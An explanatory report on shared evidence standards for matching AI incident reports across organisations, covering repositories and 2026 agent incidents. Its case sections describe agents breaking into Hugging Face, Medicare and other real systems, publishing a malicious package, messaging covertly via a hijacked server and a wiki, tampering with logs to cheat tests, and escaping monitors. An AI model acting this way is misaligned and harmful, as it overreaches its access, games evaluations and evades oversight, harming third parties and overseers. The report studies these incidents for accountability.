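# Shared evidence standards for matching AI incidents across organisations

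## What does it mean to match AI incidents across organisations?

Matching AI incidents means deciding whether reports from different organisations describe the same event, or separate events with the same cause. This is needed because most AI products involve several companies. One company trains the model, another provides it to customers, and a third runs the servers or the software tools that the model calls. When something goes wrong, each company holds some of the evidence. The person harmed may have no contract with any of them, and may not know that an AI system was involved.

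Reports of such failures go to regulators, developers, security teams and repositories, which are collections of incident records kept for people outside the organisations involved. Little information passes between them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect a competitor's model. Repositories do not interoperate and have no common way of discovering one another's records, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a specification from the European standards body ETSI.

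### Incidents, hazards, near misses and flaws

Much of the later work starts from a definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident occurs when an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health (including mental health), to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

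The OECD also has a higher grade, the serious incident, for deaths, serious injury to health and comparably grave damage of the other kinds. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. This matters for matching because a hundred minor leaks at a hundred firms will look minor to each firm until somebody connects them.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is turning the OECD's work into a formal standard, due in late 2027, and its working draft defines "incident" more broadly than the OECD does. Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, quotes the draft's definition of an incident as an event "associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm". A note to the definition explicitly includes near misses. So if an AI system drafts a message containing a stranger's medical details and a filter blocks it before anyone reads it, an organisation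 following the OECD files a hazard and one following the ISO draft files an incident. A search for "incidents" alone will find only the second report. This report uses "incident" in the OECD sense, but a sound matching procedure has to compare what happened and ignore the label.

The EU's AI Act adds a legal definition of "serious incident", given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It largely matches the OECD's definition, but it includes any infringement of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, whereas the OECD's requires a serious breach. This difference could matter for leaks. The Act also calls the developer a "provider", a term that covers a company that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. A firm that commissions its own branded assistant can therefore be both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses a system). Two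 reports of one event might then correctly name different companies as the provider.

A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that can cause incidents. One flaw may cause many incidents or none.

### One leak at two firms

In an invented case, a hotel chain and an insurer each run a customer-service agent, an AI system that reads customers' messages, looks up their records and acts without a person approving each step. Both agents run on the same developer's model and fetch records through a lookup tool that a cloud company sells. On Monday, the hotel's agent answers a guest's question about late checkout and includes another guest's name, home address and booking dates. On Thursday, the insurer's agent sends one policyholder's claim file to another. The following week, a fraudster uses the details the hotel's agent disclosed to telephone the guest they belong to.

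| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact model version and recent changes to it; the text going into and out of the model, if it keeps that text; traffic from both firms | Whether the record belonged to the person asking; any harm that followed |
| Deployer (the hotel chain or the insurer) | The conversation; its own instructions to the agent; the agent's permissions; who both customers are | Changes inside the model; faults inside the tool; the leak at the other firm |
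| Cloud and tool provider | Each lookup, with its time, the account used, the record requested and the record returned; traffic from both firms | The conversation behind the lookup; what the agent did with the answer |
| Affected party | The fraudulent call and the money lost | That an AI agent had any part in it; which model or tool it used |

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) think investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. The division follows from these kinds of evidence, and no single party has all of them. The developer may have less than the table suggests, since Ezell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which they store no inputs or outputs by default.

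Matching these incidents is difficult because the necessary information is split between parties. Only the developer and the cloud company have traffic from both the hotel chain and the insurer, so only they could notice that two leaks in one week look alike. But to them a leak looks like ordinary traffic. The hotel chain and the guest know that something went wrong, but they can't see what happened at the insurer.

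### Duplicates, linked reports and shared causes

Suppose a repository receives five reports of these events: two newspaper stories that both rest on the defrauded guest's account, a notice from the hotel chain, a fault report from the cloud company, and a notice from the insurer. The newspaper stories are duplicate reports because they describe the same event from the same vantage point. If the hotel chain's notice and the cloud company's fault report concern the same lookup, they are linked reports, each covering part of one chain of events. The insurer's notice concerns a different event, which may or may not share a cause with the hotel's.

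Finding duplicates helps to count each incident only once. Two accounts from the same vantage point share many details, so matching the date, place, company and type of harm is usually enough. Deciding what counts as one incident takes more thought. If the hotel's agent leaks 300 records over a weekend, that could be one incident or 300. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records of 1,901 incidents, treats one harmful event or one continuous episode as a single incident and includes later lawsuits, fines and recalls in it. It counts separate occurrences of the same kind as separate incidents, and does the same when different actors cause the same harm. Under that rule, the hotel's leaks over the weekend are one incident and the insurer's leak is another.

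When reports of the same incident are not matched, the incident can be counted more than once, as crash reporting for automated vehicles in the United States shows. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2021) complained that a single crash could produce four reports, one from the manufacturer and one each from the suppliers of the camera, the radar and the processors. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, warns that some of its totals may exceed the number of crashes for this reason among others. Duplicate reports can also distort trends. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) divided 537 reported incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025 by estimated mileage of 57 million and 187 million, and found a fall from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Part of such a fall could come from fewer companies reporting each crash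 rather than from fewer crashes per mile.

NHTSA has since narrowed the duty. According to a notice in the Federal Register, several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they hold different information about it. This exception separates duplicates from linked reports. A repository can safely set aside a second copy of the same account because it adds nothing. But a radar supplier's data on what the sensor registered may be the only evidence of why the car failed to brake, so discarding it as a duplicate could lose the explanation.

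Linking reports helps investigators reconstruct what happened and in what order. Similarity of description is a poor guide, since linked reports may share hardly any words. The hotel chain writes about a guest and a privacy breach, while the cloud company writes about a lookup that returned the wrong row at 14:02. To link the two reports, somebody needs a detail that both companies recorded independently, such as a request number, an account identifier or a time exact enough to single out one lookup among thousands. Ezell and colleagues describe how this works inside one company, OpenAI, where a user can attach a conversation's identifier to a complaint and staff can then find the logs for that conversation. For this to work between companies, the identifier has to be preserved when one system hands over to the next.

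The search for a shared cause serves prevention, since one repair can then protect every firm exposed. It again needs different evidence, because the two leaks happened on different days, to different people, at different companies, and the details that help identify duplicates would misleadingly suggest that the leaks are unrelated. Investigators need to establish what the two systems had in common and whether that common part caused the leaks. In the invented case, the lookup records could provide much of this evidence. If both agents asked for the right customer and the tool returned someone else, investigators would suspect the tool. If both asked for the wrong customer, they would suspect the model or the way each firm set up its agent, and would next check whether other deployers saw such errors after the same model update.

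The hotel's leak could also have come from the tool and the insurer's from the agent, which would make the resemblance a coincidence. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from driving in which two accidents involved the same vehicle and similar harms, but one followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A coarse classification could label both as collisions with the same technical cause.

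The AI Incident Database, a public repository that takes submissions from volunteers, has a concept close to a shared cause. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define a "variant" as an event with the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. They wanted to spare editors from writing up every repeat, such as each misidentification by one face-recognition system at a checkpoint. The concept is too narrow for prevention, because if a faulty tool plugged into two companies' models caused an incident at each, the two incidents would not count as variants of each other, since the AI systems differ.

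A mistake in one task leads to mistakes in the others. If the repository treats the hotel chain's notice and the cloud company's fault report as two events, it will mistake a single leak for a pattern. If it merges the hotel and insurer cases as duplicates, it will leave the insurer's customer out of the count and lose the best clue that the problem affects more than one firm.

### What an evidence standard has to settle

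A shared evidence standard would set in advance which fields a report contains, which supporting records each organisation keeps, how confident anyone must be before declaring a match, and who may see what.

Reporting fields have had the most attention, but current practice still leaves out details needed for matching. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the location. Most of the systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's own format, in which the system's name, its version and the date are all optional. A report without a version can still be counted, but it is of little use for finding a shared cause.

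A completed field is only the reporter's statement, so someone has to keep the records needed to check it. For agents, the most important record is the agent trace, a time-stamped record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and permissions. Traces do not last by default. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If the defrauded guest needs six weeks to trace the call back to the hotel, the developer's evidence may be gone. Repairs can also destroy evidence. After a serious incident with a high-risk system, an AI Act provision reproduced by ETSI bars the provider from altering the system in ways that could affect later study of the causes until it has told the authorities.

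Matching also requires deciding how much confidence is enough. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty in incident reporting is unavoidable, and looks for ways to handle doubt about cause, extent of harm and technical detail. Existing thresholds vary with their purpose. The AI Act requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood" of one. *Whose Risks Count?* has a language model judge whether two records report the same incident, repeats the check twice without showing the earlier verdict, and accepts the majority result. That seems a reasonable threshold for a research count, where a wrong merger can be corrected later, but a reckless one for telling every customer of the cloud company to switch off its lookup tool. A standard probably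 needs a separate threshold for each task, and a way to mark a match as "possible" without anyone reading it as "confirmed". It also has to keep matching separate from attribution, which means establishing which system, run by whom, carried out an action. Two firms can be sure that the same outside agent got into both their networks while neither knows who was running it.

Access is harder, because the details needed to match incidents are often the ones that companies or victims most want to keep private. Companies have asked NHTSA to keep the automated system's version and the written narrative confidential in its published crash data, and the regulator shortens dates to the month and year. These are among the first details an outsider would compare to decide whether two reports describe the same crash. The hotel chain has a similar problem because its transcript identifies two guests,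 but the cloud company needs only the time and the request number to find the lookup.

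## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about matching?

In July 2026, two companies were in much the same position as the invented hotel chain and its cloud provider. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had logs of a break-in by AI agents but did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI's agents were misbehaving on its research network while it tested how well they could hack. Both companies were investigating the same agents, but OpenAI did not realise this until four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

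### Two investigations of one break-in

OpenAI had warnings before the break-in began. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network on 27 June. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking evaluation, a test of what a model can do with some of its safeguards switched off, and found that agents were using an internal server to leave each other messages. The on-call team advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and preserved its storage, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

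These alerts concerned OpenAI's own network and could not have revealed the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, but they could have led OpenAI to watch the same agents more closely. According to OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another internal team had seen an agent using the messages, as well as some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered. People inside one company therefore had three sets of observations about related behaviour, and nobody had put them together.

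Hugging Face had the other half of the evidence. It detected the intrusion within days and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It used its log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct a timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and extract indicators, which are observable signs of an attack that others can search for. AI tools did this in hours, but the company had to use a model it could run itself because commercial models refused to process the attack data. Hugging Face could not determine from the log which model was behind the agents or who was running them. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but did not suggest that a developer was testing its own unreleased model.

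OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer. It wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd account activity on the research network. Nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face at the time, and OpenAI later concluded that the activity had played no part in the break-in. While investigating it, though, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI recognised the connection when it received that reply.

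OpenAI's report describes a match based on the two shared credentials as "possible". That caution seems right, because the agents had also been using credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and two unrelated intruders can pick up the same exposed key. Two more details made a coincidence implausible: Hugging Face's investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had recorded these details without knowing that the other had them, and linked reports need this kind of evidence. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

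The match came nine days after the first intrusion, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and about one day after the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. Some of the four days after disclosure were probably avoidable, because Hugging Face's public post included no indicators. If the company had already found the server name or the storage account by 16 July, and had published either, OpenAI could have searched its own records that day. Hugging Face would have had decent reasons to withhold these details, since publishing them can warn an attacker and the storage account belonged to somebody else. A confidential channel between AI companies would have helped with both problems, though in this case the company responsible would have been one of the recipients.

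With both sets of records, the companies could explain things that neither could explain alone. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. OpenAI knew the agents were looking for the answers to their test.

### One incident, several descriptions

Matching the public accounts by their fields alone would still be difficult. In its announcement, OpenAI blamed a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable "pre-release" one. A week later, it said the second was a research prototype it had never meant to release. In August, it called this prototype an "internal-only research model" in the technical report and "Internal Model 1" in the summary. OpenAI alone could therefore have given three different entries for the same model on a form that asked for the model's name.

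The reported dates also vary. Two outside organisations, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, jointly investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The copy that Redwood Research (2026) posted gives the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), gives 7 to 13 July, which he describes as the period that OpenAI defined. Software that matched start dates to within a week would treat the two accounts as describing different incidents.

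The joint investigation is also easy to count twice, because both organisations host the report and the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, could suggest that there were two independent reports. There was one, by three people who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It is more relevant to how the agents behaved than to whether the two companies had seen the same event. The outside check relevant to the match came from CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI engaged to validate its understanding of what the agents had done on both networks.

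Greenblatt reports that some agents tried to tamper with logs as part of attempts to cheat on the test. A second organisation's records are therefore also useful for exposing false entries in the first organisation's records, provided that the agents did not have access to both.

Investigators also had to decide where the incident ended. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. In the August report it named Modal, a cloud company, and said that agents had taken over a Modal customer's application without compromising Modal's own platform. It referred to another service only as "Organization 1". Withholding the name protects a company that suffered little harm, but if that company publishes its own report, outsiders will struggle to match it to OpenAI's.

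In late May, before the July break-in, other OpenAI agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the two events were connected, and the May one happened during unrelated research. An outsider who compared the companies, the platform and the use of exposed credentials would probably have merged them. They are separate incidents, though they may well share a cause in the way OpenAI trained or confined its agents.

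### One disclosure and 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April.

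The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing, so there was no second report to match. In one of the incidents, Claude put a malicious package on a public software registry for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The registry's automatic defences removed the package, so the registry probably had a record of the upload, but nobody connected it with Claude until Anthropic's search.

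Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,002. Claude attacked the same organisation in four runs of one test, so the three incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501. Neither figure is the chance that an agent with internet access will attack an outside organisation, because Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and it may have done so in far fewer. US Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to the company that it had not fully explained what period, models or types of evaluation the total covered. All three incidents arose in tests built by one supplier, Irregular. Unless every run came from Irregular's tests, the average understates the rate in those tests and overstates it in the others.

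Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The apparent rate fell more than 2,500-fold, to about one incident in 120 million transcripts, even though the number of known incidents had risen from three to four.

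The wider search could still have missed incidents. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, so it would have dropped any incident that left no such signs. Claude then reviewed what remained, and a model may be poor at judging related models. Anthropic found that a different monitoring tool, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the software-registry incident because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The wider search did find all four known incidents again, but Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else of similar or worse severity, which leaves room for milder cases. Anthropic could also search only the transcripts it held. Its assessment did not cover another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,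 had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

The four incidents were easy to group once Anthropic had found them, because all came from Irregular's tests and in each a configuration error had left internet access open. Each involved a different Claude model, so the AI Incident Database would not count them as variants of one another, even though properly isolating the tests would have prevented them all. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the supplier's engineers had given a fictional target company a name that coincided with a real web domain, although they normally check for such overlaps. Anthropic's transcripts could not have shown this. The account matches Anthropic's description of the most serious of the July cases.

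Anthropic's explanation changed, however. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. After studying the three July cases further, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had been reckless. If a repository had recorded a single cause on 30 July, a later investigator would sensibly have looked for other developers that used Irregular's tests, but might never have looked for the same bias in Claude elsewhere.

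### How other affected parties found out

The Australian government learned from OpenAI about a break-in that had happened nearly three months earlier. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) comes from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, on 10 September.

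That email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. They treated it as a vulnerability report and by 15 September had confirmed that the weakness was real, but not that OpenAI's agent had used it. To match the two organisations' records, somebody would have to compare the portal's logs for the early morning of 19 June with the agent's trace. OpenAI did offer supporting evidence. A report that gave a standard label for the event and the time of access near the top might have reached the right people sooner. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. The government was slow too, but OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days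 between the break-in and the news reaching his office.

OpenAI has said less about another case. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in their tests. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the takeover. It said the case was similar to others it had already disclosed, and argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour.

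The wiki case resembles the message board in the Hugging Face case closely enough to suggest a shared cause. In its August summary, OpenAI said it believes that unauthorised messaging began as a side effect of training agents to work together, which could explain both cases. The wiki's owner could use the site's own records to find out what the agents had written, but testing whether the two cases have the same origin would require OpenAI's training records.

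A case from October went much better. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in which agents probed the group's site and impersonated its staff without reaching private data. In the OECD's terms, these look more like near misses than incidents. The agents were part of an evaluation by the firm Trajectory Labs, which published its own account the same day. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both accounts. Trajectory Labs disclosed that it had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight. Epoch AI could not have learned about the medical leave from its own website's records.

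Because each organisation knew about the other, readers did not have to work out that the reports were related and could use one account to check the other. Neely thinks each side was candid because it knew the other would publish. This is plausible, but one pair of reports is weak evidence. The reports also leave open how many incidents to count. Trajectory Labs moved the agents to a copy of the website, but the agents returned to the live one twice. A repository could count three events, as Epoch AI does, or a single episode within one evaluation.

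### Events that nobody has disclosed

Where the dates are available, the delay was much shorter when the affected party noticed the intrusion for itself.

| Event | Who noticed first | Delay before the other side knew |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face, within days | 9 days, until OpenAI recognised its own agents |
| Anthropic's three July disclosures, the earliest from April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | Almost three months or longer for the earliest |
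| Anthropic's fourth incident, from January | Anthropic, in August | At least six months |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 84 days, until agency staff saw the email |

Four rows are a small sample, and the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, which made it easier to notice. Yet even with quick detection and thousands of events, Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to find out whose agents were involved. In every row, the developer's own records showed whose agents they were.

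Those records existed because all of these agents ran in a developer's internal tests or training, where the developer could keep full transcripts and search them months later. Such a search is harder with ordinary products. If the invented hotel chain had an agreement that its developer would store nothing, the developer could not run a search like Anthropic's, even if it wanted to.

People who start from traces on the public internet often get no further than Hugging Face did on 16 July. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects agent activity that the research group and its volunteers have found online. One entry, from October 2026, describes what may be an agent searching historical newspapers across five archives, and lists the model and operator as unknown. The operator may have a complete record of those searches without knowing that anyone noticed them.

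Public cases also reflect who chooses to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not measure how often each company's agents misbehave. Companies shared two more incidents anonymously, so outsiders probably can't tell whether either already appears in a public account. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

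These incidents don't include the kind of case Hugging Face suspected early on, in which the agents ran on an open-weight model. If Hugging Face had been right, there might have been no developer with transcripts to search. The match would then have depended on whoever was running the agents finding Hugging Face's credentials in their own files and deciding to get in touch.

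## How well do public incident repositories connect related reports?

Public repositories are good at collecting several accounts of one event. They seldom reveal connections that nobody has announced, because they rely mostly on news stories and public statements, which rarely include the details that would link two organisations' records. The four repositories below differ mainly in who decides that two sources belong together. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies.

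| Repository | Where its material comes from | Who groups it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News, company statements, court and regulators' documents; anyone can submit | Human editors | 6,173 reports in May 2026; incident numbers up to 1618 by the end of July |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, mainly news; anyone can submit | Human editors | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
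| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News articles | Software and language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in early 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | Nobody; it keeps the existing groups and a language model adds labels | 1,600 incidents |

### Grouping by editors

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a single source, such as a news story or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short summary of one event, and any number of reports can be linked to its ID. The database's director gave the count of reports in a talk, McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents at about the same time, an average of roughly four reports per incident.

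The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors who receive a new report to first search the existing incidents by company, system, place, case name and any distinctive phrase. A new source about a known event goes under that event's number, even if it adds victims or describes a later lawsuit or fine. If the event is new but resembles a known one, the editor can record it as a variant, or give it its own number and link the two as related. An editor who can't tell which applies should keep the report and ask for a review.

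A careful reader can tell similar incidents apart. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists two reported crashes into Chicago bus shelters, one by a Serve Robotics delivery robot on 22 March 2026 and one by a Coco robot two days later. The editors gave them separate numbers, 1567 and 1568. Software that compared only the place, the week and the type of harm might have merged them. It is less clear whether the crashes share a cause, because the first title mentions a failure to detect glass and the second gives no cause.

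Atherton and McGregor warn that linking two incidents as related does not prove that they share a cause. They usually prefer this link to the variant label when the system in either incident is unknown. News stories often don't name the system, so editors will probably never record many true repeats as variants.

The rules also permit overlapping records. A disinformation campaign and a single video from it can have separate numbers if the video has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences. The separate record makes the video easier to find, but anyone counting incidents has to notice the overlap.

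AIAAIC also relies on human reviewers. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and later opened to the public, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, covers cases of demonstrable harm and cases in which secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. An AIAAIC entry may therefore have no counterpart in the AI Incident Database. For example, Atherton and McGregor's rules would probably exclude an AIAAIC entry about smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI, because they require an AI system to have helped cause the harm.

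### The record of the Hugging Face break-in

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) groups 12 reports on the break-in at Hugging Face: one from Hugging Face, two from OpenAI, eight news articles and one reconstruction by outside researchers. Hugging Face could not identify the attacker in its disclosure of 16 July, but a reader who starts from that report will find OpenAI's admission in the same entry. This is useful, but the editors did not have to discover the link, because OpenAI had already named Hugging Face in its announcement.

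The incident date is 11 July 2026. Editors inferred this date from Hugging Face's account of an intrusion over the weekend before its disclosure, and explained the inference in a note. Other notes describe the agents' activity in early July and from 9 to 13 July, so readers can see why another account might give an earlier start.

The field for the systems involved has eight entries, which range from GPT-5.6 Sol to broad classes such as "Large language models". The second OpenAI model is listed as "Unidentified pre-release OpenAI model", so a search of this field for "Internal Model 1", the name OpenAI later gave it, would find nothing.

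The grouping also has gaps. The listed harmed parties are OpenAI and Hugging Face, but a Reuters article in the group reports that the agents also compromised a customer of Modal. If that customer published its own account, an editor would have to find the connection in the text of the articles. METR and Redwood Research's joint investigation is not among the 12 reports.

The editors picked one similar incident, from September, in which OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts. The page gives no reason for the choice. It has no link to the agents' use of Hugging Face in May or to the incidents in Anthropic's tests. An investigator looking for a shared cause would probably want to see those first.

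### Grouping by software

The OECD's monitor holds about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database because software does the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news-tracking service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. The monitor selects the clusters about AI, and language models classify each one as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They first classify a summary of the cluster, then the individual articles, and the cluster gets the most common label among its articles. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title, a summary and details such as the country, type of harm and severity.

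Before adding an event, the monitor checks for an existing record of it. Software turns the new event's summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar lists. A language model then determines whether any of these belongs with the new event. If none does, the monitor creates a new incident or hazard entry.

The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, so the monitor would have recorded two incidents unless the final comparison linked them. Linking them would have been harder because the monitor writes each summary when it adds the event, and a summary from 17 July could not have mentioned OpenAI.

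Mengesha and colleagues think the four-day window has probably affected the monitor's totals, since coverage of one incident can continue for months or years. They also found that the monitor picks up articles that combine several incidents into one story. The AI Incident Database sometimes gives a cluster of closely related events a single title. The short window raises the number of incidents and grouping events can lower it, so the ratio of six to one is a poor guide to how many more events the OECD has found. The monitor's daily output is also uncertain, because the OECD's page gives it as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another.

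The MIT tracker relies on the AI Incident Database to group reports into incidents and does no matching of its own. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model reads the database's reports and labels each incident by risk, cause, severity and other categories. Any mistake in the database's grouping therefore carries over to the tracker.

The tracker's team has tested its labels, however. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The invented hotel chain and its cloud provider would hold different documents and would presumably agree even less, so a difference in severity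 ratings is weak evidence about whether two reports describe the same event.

Language models did about as well as the reviewers. The best of the eight tested, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five sets of labels. For one set, it did so only after the team had improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents, so its results on new incidents may be worse. The pilot did not test whether a model can recognise that two accounts describe the same event, the skill the OECD's monitor depends on.

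### Fields that the databases lack

An outsider could also try to match entries in different repositories. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) submitted one incident to the AI Incident Database and another to AIAAIC, then compared the data that each makes available. Only six fields appeared in both: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Each database assigns its own numbers, so they don't help match entries. Only AIAAIC had fields for the country, sector and name of the system, while the AI Incident Database had a field for the people harmed that AIAAIC lacked. Anyone comparing two entries could check the date, the companies and the wording, but would have to search the text for the system and the people harmed.

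A second paper by the same researchers, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), proposed 26 public fields and checked both databases against them. Neither database had a field for severity, cause or system version. They also lacked separate fields for psychological harm, property damage and harm to human rights. The second paper lists AIAAIC as having no summary, while the first counts a description among the shared fields, so deciding whether two databases have the same field evidently takes some judgement.

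The finding on severity and cause holds for the standard fields, but the AI Incident Database also had optional ones. Its *CSETv0* page describes a classification by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that includes the overall severity of harm. Another classification covers technical causes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports only 214 incidents with CSET's harm classification and 188 with the one for causes, out of more than 750 in 2024. Annotators using the classification of causes mark each cause as known or merely potential and save the passage they relied on. This practice is worth copying because it lets a later editor upgrade or withdraw the judgement.

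Some of these gaps have since narrowed. The AI Incident Database now has a standard field for the systems involved, although editors can leave it blank when they revise older incidents. Severity ratings generated by a language model are available for the OECD's incidents and, through the MIT tracker, for most of those in the AI Incident Database.

The repositories are still weak at connecting reports by system version or cause. The database's guide has no separate field for version, and Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with that name in 2026. The MIT tracker's labels for cause include the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it, but thousands of unrelated incidents could share those labels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a new repository with required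 fields for how an agent failed, found that the AI Incident Database has only optional, partial coverage of this and that the other three repositories have no explicit fields for it.

### What never reaches a repository

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that both hand-edited databases draw mainly on news and trade media. The OECD chose press reports as a starting point because companies do not disclose many incidents, and its *AI Incidents* page acknowledges that the published cases are probably a small subset of all incidents. Two related incidents can be matched only if both are in that subset. If journalists cover the hotel's leak but not the insurer's, the databases' editors cannot connect them.

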